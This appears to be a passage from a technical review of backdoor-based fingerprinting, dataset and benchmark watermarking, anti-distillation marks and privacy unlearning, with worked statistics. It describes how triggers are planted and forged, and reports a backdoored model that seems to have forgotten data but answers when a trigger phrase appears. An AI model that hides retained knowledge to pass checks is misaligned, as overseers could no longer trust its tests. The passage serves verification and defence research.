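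These experiments covered only image classifiers, and the claimant had data similar to the accused developer's. A model trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim falsely. It is unclear how far the attack carries over to planted marks in language models. With Chain & Hash, a false claimant could keep rewording the questions until the assigned answers are ones most language models would give anyway.

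Natural fingerprints have a similar problem. HuRef computes a language model's fingerprint from its weights and a set of input words, and *SELF* (2025) reports that a claimant could make an unrelated model look related by choosing those words. Another method, REEF, compares models' internal activity on a set of texts. On one dataset, it gave seven models similarity scores with Llama 2 of 0.59 to 0.68, out of a maximum of 1, even though they were unrelated to it.

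Liu and colleagues propose four safeguards, and each has a cost:

- The judge trains several independent models and rejects any triggers that these models match too. This is expensive, and a claimant who can query the judge's models might learn to avoid matching them, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for them.
- The judge chooses the triggers. For planted marks, every owner would then have to go to the judge before releasing a model, even though few models ever end up in a dispute.
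- Developers train their models to resist adversarial examples. In one test this cut the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the midway pass mark of 29%. It also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.
- Customers sign the queries they send. This fits only a scheme that marks a model's answers to its customers, and a claimant could still collude with a customer.

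### Newer designs

Nasery and colleagues recommend that test questions look like ordinary ones, that planted replies not be detectable from the model's confidence, that the test not depend on memorised wording, and that learning about one mark not reveal others. Several newer schemes meet some of these conditions.

In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) replace fixed replies with planted knowledge. They invented two families with six members in all, wrote more than 300 short texts about them and trained the model on these texts. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each planted text, and of other texts that were never planted, and measures how closely each continuation matches the original. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted text gets a closer match than a randomly chosen unplanted one. A score of 50% is therefore no evidence of ownership,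 and an unmarked model scored 55%.

The texts read naturally, and an existing method for extracting planted replies found nothing. Xu and colleagues say the test probes the model's understanding, but it looks more like a test of memorisation, because they trained the model on the texts 300 times and score word overlap with the originals. After some fine-tuning, the score fell to 62%, too close to the unmarked model's 55% to convince a judge.

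*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Dual-Layer Nested Fingerprinting, which hides the trigger better but keeps the fixed reply. The trigger combines a style, such as Shakespearean English, with a particular choice of words, and neither works alone. If one trigger leaks, the owner can make new ones by the same rule. Only 3 in 10,000 ordinary prompts set off the planted reply. But the reply is always the same short sentence, so once a dispute has revealed it, an operator can watch for it whatever the trigger. Some mixtures of the marked model with another also erased the mark completely.

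Once an owner reveals a trigger in a dispute, thieves can train it out of their copies. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using a different text in each dispute. A registration authority first draws a secret key and chooses a collection of ordinary texts. The key determines a small encoder, kept outside the model, that turns each text into a coded string. The owner trains the model to turn the strings back into the texts. In a dispute, the judge sends a coded string to the suspect service and compares the reply with the original text. Having the authority choose the texts is also one of the safeguards against false claims.

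An error-correcting code lets the judge recover a text even if the operator changes part of the reply. With 40 spare symbols, it can correct up to 20 wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues report success in every test on 12 models, including against paraphrased replies and a thief who trained away one leaked pair. The ownership training lowered Mistral 7B's score on a language benchmark from 64% to 55%, though two older schemes lowered it further.

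Their tests against an opponent who knows the scheme used guessed keys, including one that differed from the real key by a single character. None activated the mark. That is good evidence that outsiders can't trigger it, but little evidence that the proof would work against an operator who recognises the test. The coded strings look nothing like a customer's question, so an operator could spot them and refuse to answer, exploiting one of the weaknesses that Nasery and colleagues identified. The main experiments didn't test this, because the operator tampered with replies but always let the question reach the model.

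*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes TOPF, a method that avoids recognisable questions by planting nothing in the model. It sends ordinary prompts to the suspect service and collects the replies. The owner's model and several public models then calculate the probability of each successive word in those replies. A trained network compares the resulting patterns and classifies the suspect as closer to the owner's model or to the public ones. The method needs only the text of the replies, and about 20 prompts are enough.

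At a false-positive rate of 3%, TOPF identified between 54% and 100% of derived models, depending on the original model. A search through many innocent services would falsely accuse about three in every hundred, which is far too many. Fine-tuning and merging moved derived models away from their source. Yang and colleagues did not test TOPF against thieves who adapt to it, and leave that for future work.

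Only the natural fingerprint by Vasilakos, which needs access to a model's internal activity, has had a direct test of that kind. The attacker knew the whole procedure but not the owner's private test inputs, and trained two models to look unrelated to their originals. This succeeded completely on substitute inputs, but on the owner's inputs the similarity stayed above the pass mark throughout.

| Method | What the owner checks | Result after changes to the model | Test against an opponent who knows the scheme |
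|---|---|---|---|
| KinGuard | Continuations of planted texts | Score of 62 to 100% after fine-tuning (50% is chance) | None |
| DNF | One fixed reply | 34 to 98% of triggers still work after fine-tuning | None |
| iSeal | Recovery of a text from its coded form | 100% success after fine-tuning | Guessed keys only |
| TOPF | Word probabilities in ordinary replies | 82 to 96% accuracy over several kinds of change | None |
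| Vasilakos's method | Internal activity on private inputs | Recognises fine-tuned and merged models | Passed on two models |

The results in the third column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Figures can differ even for the same scheme. Xiong and colleagues found that Instructional Fingerprinting completely survived fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca instructions, but in the *KinGuard* experiments, a different variant scored 0% with the same model and dataset.

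### What a court would need

A court or arbitrator would first need a record that predates the dispute. Liu and colleagues want this dated commitment to cover the claimant's identity and model, the triggers, and the expected answers. They also want the judge to fix the pass mark before any claim arrives and to use the same one for everybody. Otherwise a claimant could see the score and then argue for a pass mark that it meets.

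The court would also need evidence that unrelated models fail the test. A calculated probability that such a model would pass by chance is enough only if someone other than the claimant drew the triggers and answers at random. If the claimant chose them, an expert should test them on unrelated models built for the same task. Models released after the commitment date would be the best controls, because the claimant could not have tuned the triggers to them.

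Courts may be able to order a neutral expert to examine the accused model's weights, an inspection that owners usually can't get. The expert could then run the model directly, bypassing any changes the operator makes to its replies. Xiong and colleagues object that arbitrary access to weights would let dishonest claimants steal models by suing their developers. A sensible compromise would be to treat a match through the online service as grounds for a confidential inspection, not as final proof. Yang and colleagues similarly advise using results from their method only as supporting evidence.

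A match shows at most that one model descends from another. It doesn't show who made the copy or whether a licence allowed it, and the company running the model may have obtained it from someone else in good faith. A failed test proves even less if the operator could have suppressed the marks.

Nasery and colleagues cite two incidents as evidence of a real need for such tests: the leaked Mistral model and Llama3-V. They report that Llama3-V was withdrawn after public scrutiny that used black-box fingerprinting, so this kind of evidence has already helped settle a public dispute. Xiong and colleagues cite a lawsuit by the carmaker Tesla against a former employee and a startup over AI trade secrets. Neither group cites a ruling that depended on a planted mark. That doesn't prove there has been none, since companies often settle such disputes in private.

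## Can planted triggers reveal who trained on protected data?

Unlike a model owner, a dataset owner can plant a backdoor only by poisoning the data, and she usually has only black-box access to the suspect model. She has to show that her examples were in the training set, even if the developer built the model from scratch without copying anyone's weights.

### Marking part of a dataset

*Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic method. The dataset's owner picks a target label and a trigger, such as a thick black line along the top of a picture. As in the stop-sign attack, she adds the trigger to some pictures, here a random 10%, and changes their labels to the target.

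To test a suspect model, she takes 100 new pictures from other classes and submits each one twice, with and without the trigger. Suppose the service reports a probability for every label. For each picture she records the probability of the target label, which is P_plain without the trigger and P_marked with it. She then compares two hypotheses:

$$
H_0:\; P_{\text{marked}} = P_{\text{plain}} + \tau \qquad\qquad H_1:\; P_{\text{marked}} > P_{\text{plain}} + \tau
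$$

The margin τ (tau) is 0.2, so a trigger that raises the probability only slightly doesn't count. A paired t-test compares the average rise with how much the rise varies from picture to picture. It gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a rise at least this large if H₀ were true. If the p-value is below a limit fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the owner rejects H₀ and concludes that the model trained on her data.

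The trigger doesn't have to work every time. Li, Zhu and colleagues show that the test succeeds if

$$
\sqrt{m-1}\,\,(W-\beta-\tau) \;>\; t_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{W(1-W)},
$$

where m is the number of pictures, W the activation rate, β an upper limit on P_plain, and t the cut-off from the t-distribution for a p-value limit of α. With 100 pictures, a β of 0.1 and an α of 0.05, an activation rate of about 38% is just enough.

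In the experiments the rates were far higher. On CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the trigger raised the target label's probability by 0.72 to 0.99 on average, with p-values between 10⁻²³ and 10⁻¹⁸¹. Unmarked models, and marked models tested with the wrong trigger, gave p-values of 1. Marking the data lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on images. The drop was sometimes larger on other kinds of data. On one collection of graphs taken from Reddit, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 45.0% in the worst case.

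If the service returns only labels, the evidence is weaker. Li, Zhu and colleagues then use a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the label numbers. Those numbers are arbitrary, so the result depends partly on the target label's number, and the researchers advise choosing a target label numbered near the middle. The p-values for ImageNet rose as high as 0.018. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test on their own marked models. It missed one, giving a p-value of 1 although the trigger still worked on 81% of pictures.

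The tiny p-values in the stronger version show that the rise is not an accident of which 100 pictures the owner chose, but they don't give the probability that a model that wasn't trained on her data would react to her trigger. All 100 comparisons use the same trigger and the same label, so if an unrelated model happens to associate a dark line with the target class, all 100 will show the rise and the p-value will be just as small. The only protection against this is the handful of unmarked models that the researchers tested.

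A 10% share is also more than many owners can mark. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unshaken by Weak Embedding*, consider people who sell data through a broker and suspect the broker of reselling it without paying them. Their method marks only 1% of the data and spreads the marked examples over several labels, for instance 60% with label A and 20% each with B and C. The test checks both the labels a suspect model gives and their proportions. Across nine image and text datasets, the mark worked 89.4% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues argue that several known data-cleaning methods easily remove marks with a single target label, because those methods look for a pattern that always leads to the same answer.

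### Catching models that trained on the test

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with known answers. A model that has trained on the questions gets a misleadingly high score. In *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 16.1% of questions correctly on part of MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice benchmark where guessing gives 10%. After one pass of fine-tuning on the same questions, it scored 47.5%.

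Their remedy is named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to stain stolen money. Before releasing a benchmark, its makers add a short phrase, such as "Go with your gut feeling", to some of the questions and mark a fixed option as the answer, whether or not it is correct. When one such phrase was added to a tenth of the questions, the fine-tuned Llama chose the planted option 97.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% before fine-tuning.

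One trigger is not enough to accuse anyone, however, because the option a clean model chooses most often may happen to be the planted one. On MMLU-Pro, two of the five clean models matched the planted option with only one trigger.

Cheng and colleagues therefore use several triggers and draw each one's target at random:

1. The makers choose B trigger phrases. For each phrase they draw one of the K answer options, all equally likely and independently of the other draws.
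2. They mix questions containing the phrases, with the drawn options as answers, into the benchmark and publish it.
3. To test a model, they find the option it chooses most often for each phrase. If that is the option they drew, the trigger counts as activated.
4. They count the activated triggers.

As with randomly labelled ownership marks, each trigger has exactly a 1 in K chance of matching, whatever answers a clean model favours, and the number of matching triggers follows a binomial distribution. The number of matching questions does not, because all questions containing the same trigger phrase share a target.

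Suppose a benchmark has ten options and four triggers, and the makers draw the options C, H, A and F. A clean model that always answers A when unsure matches one of the four. The probability that a clean model matches three or more is

$$
P(X \ge 3) = \binom{4}{3}\,0.1^{3}\cdot 0.9 \;+\; 0.1^{4} = 0.0037,
$$

or 0.37%. The makers can calculate this before testing any model, and they need no sample of innocent models to set the pass mark. The guarantee does depend on the draws being honest, so in a dispute the makers would need to have committed to them in advance, as model owners do.

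Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each marked benchmark for one pass. The results for MMLU-Pro were:

| Triggers | Fewest activated in a model that trained on the test | Most activated in a clean model | Chance that a clean model reaches the lower contaminated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.0001% |
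| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.000073% |

On Big-Bench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks with seven options, every contaminated model activated all eight triggers, which a clean model would do 0.000017% of the time. The majority vote in step 3 lets the test work even when a backdoor is weak. One contaminated model gave the planted option on only 77% of marked questions, yet both of its triggers counted as activated.

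For questions with free-form answers, the target can be any property that is easy to check. On the Alpaca instructions, Cheng and colleagues used the opening words of the reply, with nine set phrases and a tenth group for everything else. Four of the models activated every trigger. The fifth, Llama 2, activated four of six, for a false-positive rate of 0.127%, and four of eight. (The paper gives 5.02% for the latter, but its own formula gives 0.502%.)

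Contamination is harder to detect when the benchmark is a small part of the training data. Cheng and colleagues mixed 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 from Big-Bench-Hard and looked for the MMLU-Pro triggers. The contaminated models activated between five and eight of the eight triggers. A clean model would have a 0.043% chance of matching five, so even that result would still support an accusation of contamination. But the whole mixture came to 1.6 million tokens, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test the billions used in pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text.

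The guarantee covers only false accusations. A developer who notices the phrases can delete those questions before training, so a clean result doesn't prove that the developer didn't train on the benchmark. If the benchmark is published openly, anyone who scores models on it must leave out the marked questions, since their official answers are mostly wrong, but cheaters could use a public list of those questions to delete them. The method probably works best if the benchmark's makers do the scoring themselves. It can't help with benchmarks that are already public.

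### A secret that never appears in the data

A developer could also defeat a mark by stopping the model from repeating its training text. Many providers already try to limit such repetition for privacy and copyright reasons. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by planting a secret that is not in the training text.

The secret consists of a prompt of 256 random tokens, which acts as the trigger, and a response of one to ten random tokens. The owner trains a model of her own and calculates how its weights would change if it trained on the secret. This direction of change is called the gradient. She then searches for other texts that would push the weights in nearly the same direction, by maximising

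$$
\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{secret}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{text}}\big),
$$

where each ∇L is the gradient of the training loss on that text, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide. Tokens can't change by small steps, so the search works on blends of tokens and picks actual ones at the end. The owner scatters the finished texts through her dataset. A model that trains on them moves towards knowing the secret without ever having read it.

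To test a suspect model, she submits the secret prompt and checks, at each position of the response, whether the secret token is among the model's most likely next tokens. The vocabulary in these experiments had 49,136 tokens, so a randomly drawn token has a chance of 20 in 49,136, or about 1 in 2,460, of being in the top 20 of a model that was not trained on her data. The number of hits again follows a binomial distribution, so three or more hits among 20 secret tokens would occur by luck less than once in ten million tests.

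Bouaziz and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which the planted texts made up less than 0.005%. With four secrets of five tokens each, their test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ for the largest model, whose benchmark scores did not differ noticeably from those of a clean model. An existing test that looks for signs that a model was trained on 1,000 real examples gave a p-value of 0.025 for a model of the same size. Copying the secret itself into the data planted it even more reliably, but a provider that blocks verbatim training text would also block that secret.

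The owner doesn't need to know how large the suspect model is. Texts prepared with a 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on a 135-million-parameter suspect model than texts prepared with a model of the same size as the suspect. However, the owner does need to know the suspect model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The service must also reveal the model's most likely tokens, as some services do. OpenAI's interface, for example, could return up to 20 per position.

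A more serious weakness is that the planted texts read like scrambled web pages. Bouaziz and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf quality filter over them, and it rejected every one. Developers commonly filter web text before training, so this version of the method might not survive routine cleaning, let alone a deliberate search. The researchers also did not test whether the secret survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. The experiments show that indirect planting is possible and can produce extremely strong evidence, but they show this only for small models trained on unfiltered data.

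### Forged dataset marks

The methods above assume that the accused developer does not respond, but *Forging the Unforgeable*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, considers a developer who answers with a counterfeit mark.

The forgery is possible because a classifier learns to associate the target label with a loose set of features rather than with the exact trigger, and many different patterns can produce those features. The owner's test checks only the model's responses, so any other pattern that draws the same responses also passes.

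An accused developer has everything needed to find such a pattern. First, the developer searches the published dataset for marked pictures. Triggers leave unusual fine detail, and a detector that looks for it was over 99% accurate for five of six marking methods and 90% accurate for the sixth. The suspect model's outputs for those pictures reveal the target label. The developer then trains a clean model on the remaining data. Finally, the developer trains a small image-generating network to turn random noise into a new pattern that affects the suspect model the same way the original does and, also like the original, has no effect on the clean model. This takes about 500 training steps on one graphics processor.

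The forged patterns look different from the originals but do about as well in the test. On CIFAR-10, an original trigger consisting of a faint line worked on 93.9% of pictures, and its forgery worked on 99.0%. Their p-values were about 10⁻⁵³ and 10⁻¹²¹, so the forgery looked like stronger evidence. In other settings the original did slightly better. Li, Liu and colleagues also prove that any scheme that checks only a model's responses is open to such forgery, but the proof assumes that the forger can find a pattern with exactly the same effect. Only experiments can show how often that is possible, and theirs covered only image classifiers with a single mark.

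In a dispute, the developer can use the forged pattern to offer an innocent explanation, that the backdoor is the developer's own mark and the dataset's owner merely found a second pattern that activates it. The forged pattern doesn't by itself explain why the model reacts to the owner's trigger, and because it has no effect on clean models, it confirms that the accused model contains a backdoor. But a judge who sees only the model's responses can't tell which pattern came first. The published dataset would settle this if everyone agreed on when it appeared, but owners usually share datasets through ordinary links, which leave no permanent record.

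The most direct remedy is for the data owner to register a dated hash of the trigger before releasing the data, a kind of commitment that model owners also need. Li, Liu and colleagues also suggest planting several independent marks with different target labels, or a response more complicated than a single label, so that a forger has more to reproduce. Hiding the marks better would help in principle, since the forgeries get worse when the detector finds fewer than about 80% of the marked pictures. But the detector found every picture with one kind of mark designed to be invisible.

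### Models trained on another model's answers

The same question arises with distillation, where the protected data are another model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled its Claude models using over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum that, according to the Center for Data Innovation, treats such campaigns by foreign adversaries as a national security threat. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, reports that in May Anthropic published a policy paper on distillation and competition with China. Sokhansanj urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat.

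Coverage of Anthropic's accusation describes evidence about the customers' behaviour. TryHackMe's *Hack News* reports that the company's security team noticed traffic inconsistent with normal use. Such evidence can show who asked the questions and how many they asked, but not what they did with the answers. This matters for innocent users too, because researchers who run benchmarks also send many unusual queries, and the Center for Data Innovation warns that badly drafted laws could make such work a crime. A signal that passed from the answers into a new model would show that somebody had trained the model on them.

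*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) puts such a signal into the choice of words. It builds on an earlier watermark that uses a secret key and the last two tokens to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, so the split changes at almost every step. The original model, called the teacher, slightly favours green tokens, and a student model trained on its answers picks up some of that preference.

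The earlier watermark gives every green token the same boost, including ones that make no sense in the sentence, which damages the text. Xu and colleagues use a small stand-in for the unknown student to decide which tokens are worth boosting. The adjustment for token t is proportional to

$$
q_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[t \text{ is green}] - G\big),
$$

where q_t is the probability that the stand-in gives the token, the bracketed 𝟙 is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and G is the total probability of all green tokens. If G is 0.5, a green token with probability 0.4 goes up by 0.2 units and a red one with the same probability goes down by 0.2, while a green token with probability 0.001 hardly moves. The teacher therefore spends its changes on words that a student is likely to learn.

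To test a suspect model, the owner measures how often it chooses green tokens in n different contexts. A model that wasn't trained on the protected data should do so half the time, because its choices are unrelated to the key. If the observed share is g, the p-value is at most exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²). For a share of 52% over 10,000 contexts, this bound is about 0.0003.

This signal is not a backdoor, because the planted preference is present in everything the student writes and no input switches it on. The key can only be used to measure the preference, so someone who steals it cannot use it to make the student misbehave. However, the owner has to degrade the teacher's ordinary answers to plant the signal. In the main detection test, the marked teacher solved 67% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the same teacher without marks solved 89% of a similar set in another group's experiments.

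Even with that loss of accuracy, detection is far from certain. Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones, all from a different model family than the stand-in. At a threshold that flagged none of the students trained on unmarked answers, they caught 55% of those trained on marked ones, compared with 24% for the earlier watermark at a similar loss of accuracy. No false alarms in 100 trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a company would do better to rely on the formula's limit. The signal also weakens if only part of the training data carries it, which is likely if the owner marks answers only for suspicious customers.

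Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) plant a true trigger in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. A trace is the written reasoning that a model produces before its final answer. A second language model rewrites the teacher model's traces and inserts a statement of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of them. If the statement were "marigold = 47", a student model trained on the traces would tend to produce 47 when a question mentioned marigold. The teacher's weights are unchanged, so only the student has the backdoor. The teacher's answers were slightly more accurate after rewriting (91.0% against 88.8%) because the second model corrected some mistakes.

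With 20 test questions, Ma and colleagues detected the mark in at least 99% of trials for each of three student models. With five questions, they detected it in 100% of trials for the largest student, which has 8 billion parameters, and 55% for one with 3 billion. Those rates fell to 77% and 27% when they inserted a message without rewriting the trace around it. The mark also remained detectable after a distiller paraphrased the traces, cut out the words around every equals sign, or used a training method meant to remove word-choice watermarks. All three countermeasures made the student less accurate. However, none of them involved searching for statements that recur across unrelated problems, which might make it easy to find a statement that appears in a tenth of the traces.

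The same paper separately describes rewriting the traces to make them bad training material, which cuts students' accuracy by up to 61%. This method doesn't use a trigger either. It damages everything the student does, and it discourages copying without identifying who copied.

The planted statement is easier to explain to a judge than a small excess of green words, but its false-positive rate is less certain. Ma and colleagues saw at most two false alarms in 100 trials, but each trial put new questions to the same few innocent models, so the result is weak evidence of how other innocent models would answer. An owner could fix this the way Cheng and colleagues did for benchmarks, by planting several statements and drawing each target at random from a fixed list.

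## Can a planted backdoor protect personal data?

A dataset's owner who can show that a company trained on her data may want to be paid for it. A private person whose name and photographs have ended up in training data is more likely to want them out again. Retraining a large model without them is expensive, so researchers look for cheaper methods of unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without training it again from scratch. A developer can plant a backdoor that stops the model from connecting a person's name with their face. Users can also plant backdoors in their own data, to check whether a company has deleted it as promised. (Attackers can use backdoors to steal private data too, as a later section explains.)

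### Turning a name into "a human"

In *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) try to protect people's privacy in CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with text. CLIP has two networks, called encoders, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on captioned pictures from the web brings each picture's embedding close to its caption's. To label a new picture, a user writes several possible captions, and CLIP picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. Many web captions contain names, so CLIP also learns what particular people look like.

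The identity inference attack exploits this to find out whether a certain person was in the training data. The attacker needs the person's name and some photographs of them. In these experiments the attacker had 20 photographs and a list of 1,000 names, one of them correct, and proceeded as follows:

1. Put every name into a template such as "a photo of" followed by the name.
2. For each photograph, see which of the 1,000 captions CLIP rates as the best match.
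3. Take the name that CLIP chose for the most photographs.
4. Repeat this with other templates. If the correct name wins with at least one of them, conclude that the person was in the training data.

A model that was not trained on the person's data would be unlikely to pick that name out of 1,000, so false alarms should be rare.

The defence makes a person's name the trigger. When a text contains "Joe Biden", the text encoder returns nearly the same embedding as it would if "human" replaced the name, and the embedding no longer matches photographs of Biden better than those of anyone else. Most protective backdoors need a secret trigger, but this one has to activate for everyone who types the name.

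To plant it, Hintersdorf and colleagues make a copy of the text encoder. The original, called the teacher, stays fixed, and they fine-tune the copy, called the student, to minimise

$$
-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C} d\big(M(x),\,\tilde M(x)\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} d\big(\Delta_x,\,\tilde M(x)\big)\;+\;\beta\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta\rVert .
$$

M is the teacher, M with a tilde is the student, and d is cosine similarity. The first two terms have minus signs because training minimises the whole expression, and those similarities should be as high as possible.

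- The first term covers C, a set of ordinary captions. It rewards the student for giving the same embeddings as the teacher, which preserves normal behaviour.
- The second term plants the backdoor. N is a set of captions in which a protected name has replaced a random word, so that "A boat on a lake" becomes "A boat Joe Biden a lake". The target Δ is the embedding of the same text with "human" instead of the name. The weight α was 0.6 for names.
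- The third term penalises the student's weights for moving away from the teacher's. Its weight β was 0.01 or less.

The first two terms are a version of the two-part training objective that all planters use, with α in place of λ. The method doesn't need the original training data, only the names and some generic captions. It takes a few minutes, and each extra name adds about 0.07 seconds.

Hintersdorf and colleagues chose celebrities whom the attack had correctly identified, so its success rate started at 100%. The fine-tuning reduced it to zero, whether they removed one name or 64, in all ten repetitions of each experiment and on both sizes of text encoder they tested. The choice of neutral word made no difference, and even mapping adult actors to "child" worked.

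The defence also worked in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator that uses a CLIP text encoder. The researchers removed the name "Adam Sandler" from the encoder without retraining the rest of the generator. A request for his portrait then produced an image of a man who was not recognisable as him, often in much the same pose and setting as before.

### Faces are harder to remove

Removing a name doesn't change the image encoder, so Hintersdorf and colleagues tried a second version in which the face is the trigger. They pasted altered copies of a person's face into unrelated pictures and trained the image encoder to map these pictures to one neutral embedding, the average embedding of many people's faces. About 30 photographs of the person were enough.

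The table shows the results for 64 people on the model tested most. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet pictures that CLIP labels correctly.

| Trigger | Penalty on weight changes | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | 0% | 0.05 points |
| Name | No | 0% | 0.68 points |
| Face | Yes | 11.6% | 4.73 points |
| Face | No | 9.5% | 5.92 points |

(The main text of the paper attributes the 0.05-point loss to the version without the penalty, but the appendix tables show that it belongs to the version with it.)

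Removing a single face worked every time, but after attempting to remove 64 faces from the smallest image encoder, the attack still succeeded on about half of the people. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest two reasons why faces are harder to remove than names. A name is always spelled the same way, while a face changes with angle, light and age. Face embeddings are also closer together, with an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.30 for captions containing names, so it is hard to move one face without moving its neighbours.

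Removing faces did more damage on other datasets than on ImageNet. Removing 64 faces lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 44.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 54.0% to 0.24% on FaceScrub, the collection of celebrity photographs that the faces came from. Removing 64 names had lowered FaceScrub accuracy by only 1.3 points. Hintersdorf and colleagues think the encoder may have unlearned faces in general. If so, the drop in the attack's success doesn't show that the method can remove 64 chosen people, because the model can no longer recognise other people either.

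They also changed both encoders at once, and the attack's success was zero for any number of people. That result adds little, because changing the text encoder alone had already reduced success to zero.

### Would a name filter do as well?

A developer could instead delete protected names from the text before it reaches the encoder. Hintersdorf and colleagues reject this because the filter's list of names, which is itself private, would have to be distributed with the model. This objection holds for a model that anyone can download, but not for a company that runs CLIP on its own servers and can keep the list secret. A filter there would be easier to update than a backdoor and wouldn't affect the model's accuracy.

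Even for a downloadable model, the backdoor probably doesn't keep the list of protected names secret. This is an inference from the published figures, since the experiments didn't test it. Anyone with the text encoder can compare the embedding of "a photo of Jane Doe" with that of "a photo of a human". For protected names, the average similarity was about 0.99. If the original encoder is also public, it is even easier to find protected names by running each candidate through both versions and looking for embeddings that have changed.

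The prober has to guess the names, but lists of actors, politicians or a company's employees are easy to find, and a computer can check thousands of names quickly. The backdoor therefore protects the list about as well as publishing hashes of the names would, since anyone can check a guess even though they can't read the names directly. A person who asks for protection because of a stalker might reasonably worry about that.

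The trigger also covers only one way of referring to someone. Hintersdorf and colleagues expect that "Terminator" would still lead to Arnold Schwarzenegger's face after his name is removed, though they didn't test this. A filter would have the same weakness. The researchers suggest that future work could redirect all embeddings close to a name's embedding. But a wider trigger would affect more unrelated text, and even the narrow one can't distinguish a protected person from others with the same name.

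The researchers acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee. Their evidence is that one attack fails, but that attack depends on the person's name, which is what the defence changes. They argue that attacks aimed at a single photograph should also fail because they are more specific. That seems plausible for attacks that use the text encoder, but an attacker who uses only the image encoder never encounters the trigger.

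### Deleted or only hidden?

Researchers distinguish exact from approximate unlearning. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to verify unlearning, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain that exact unlearning must produce a model that nobody could tell apart from one trained without the data, while approximate unlearning requires only similar weights or behaviour.

Hintersdorf and colleagues describe their defence as closest to approximate unlearning, but it doesn't fit that category well. The third term of their formula keeps the weights near those of a model that did learn about the person. The defended model also treats "Joe Biden" as a synonym for "human", whereas a model never trained on data about him would presumably treat the name as unfamiliar. The defence hides the information rather than removing it. When only the name is the trigger, the image encoder doesn't change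 at all, so anyone who still has the original text encoder can put it back and run the identity inference attack as before.

Work on language models shows that a model can fail to give answers it still has stored. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) applied two standard unlearning methods to a model that knew the Harry Potter books. Afterwards the model failed questions such as which class Professor McGonagall taught. Versions with a backdoor also failed, but they answered correctly when the prompt contained the phrase "current year: 2025". Both kinds of model would have passed an unlearning test that left out the trigger. Xue and colleagues identify the same weakness in all checks on behaviour, because a developer can make a model behave as if it has forgotten something when it hasn't.

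The distinction may matter legally. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their personal data deleted. Hintersdorf and colleagues read these laws as covering the trained model as well as the dataset. On that reading, their method wouldn't be enough by itself, because it leaves much of what the current model learned in place and leaves the photographs and captions in the dataset, where the next model will learn from them again. A regulator might be more lenient about a model that no longer reveals anything in practice, but there is no agreed technical standard to apply. Xue and colleagues note that a model can pass one test of forgetting and fail another, which lets a company pick the test its model passes.

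The method is easier to defend as a temporary measure. Within minutes, it can stop a product from revealing someone's personal data, while the company deletes the data and trains a replacement model.

### Checking whether a company deleted the data

A person who asks a company to delete her data normally can't see whether it does. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes that users mark their data before they upload it. Each user picks a target label and a secret trigger, such as four pixels set to a fixed value. She adds the trigger to some of her pictures and gives them the target label. Later, she asks the company to delete her data, then gives the model new pictures containing the trigger. If the company complied, the model should rarely return her target label.

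The test needs two rates. The first is the activation rate while her data is in the model, which she can measure just after training. The second is how often the target label comes up by chance when her data isn't in the model, which she can estimate by trying the trigger before she uploads anything or a different random trigger afterwards.

Suppose the trigger produces the target label 60% of the time if the company kept her data and 10% of the time if it deleted it. She sends 20 queries and accuses the company if 6 or more return the target label. With the same binomial calculation that model owners use for chance matches, the probabilities of the two possible mistakes are

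$$
P(\text{false accusation})=\sum_{k=6}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{\,20-k}\approx 0.011,
$$

$$
P(\text{missed violation})=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{20}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{\,20-k}\approx 0.0016 .
$$

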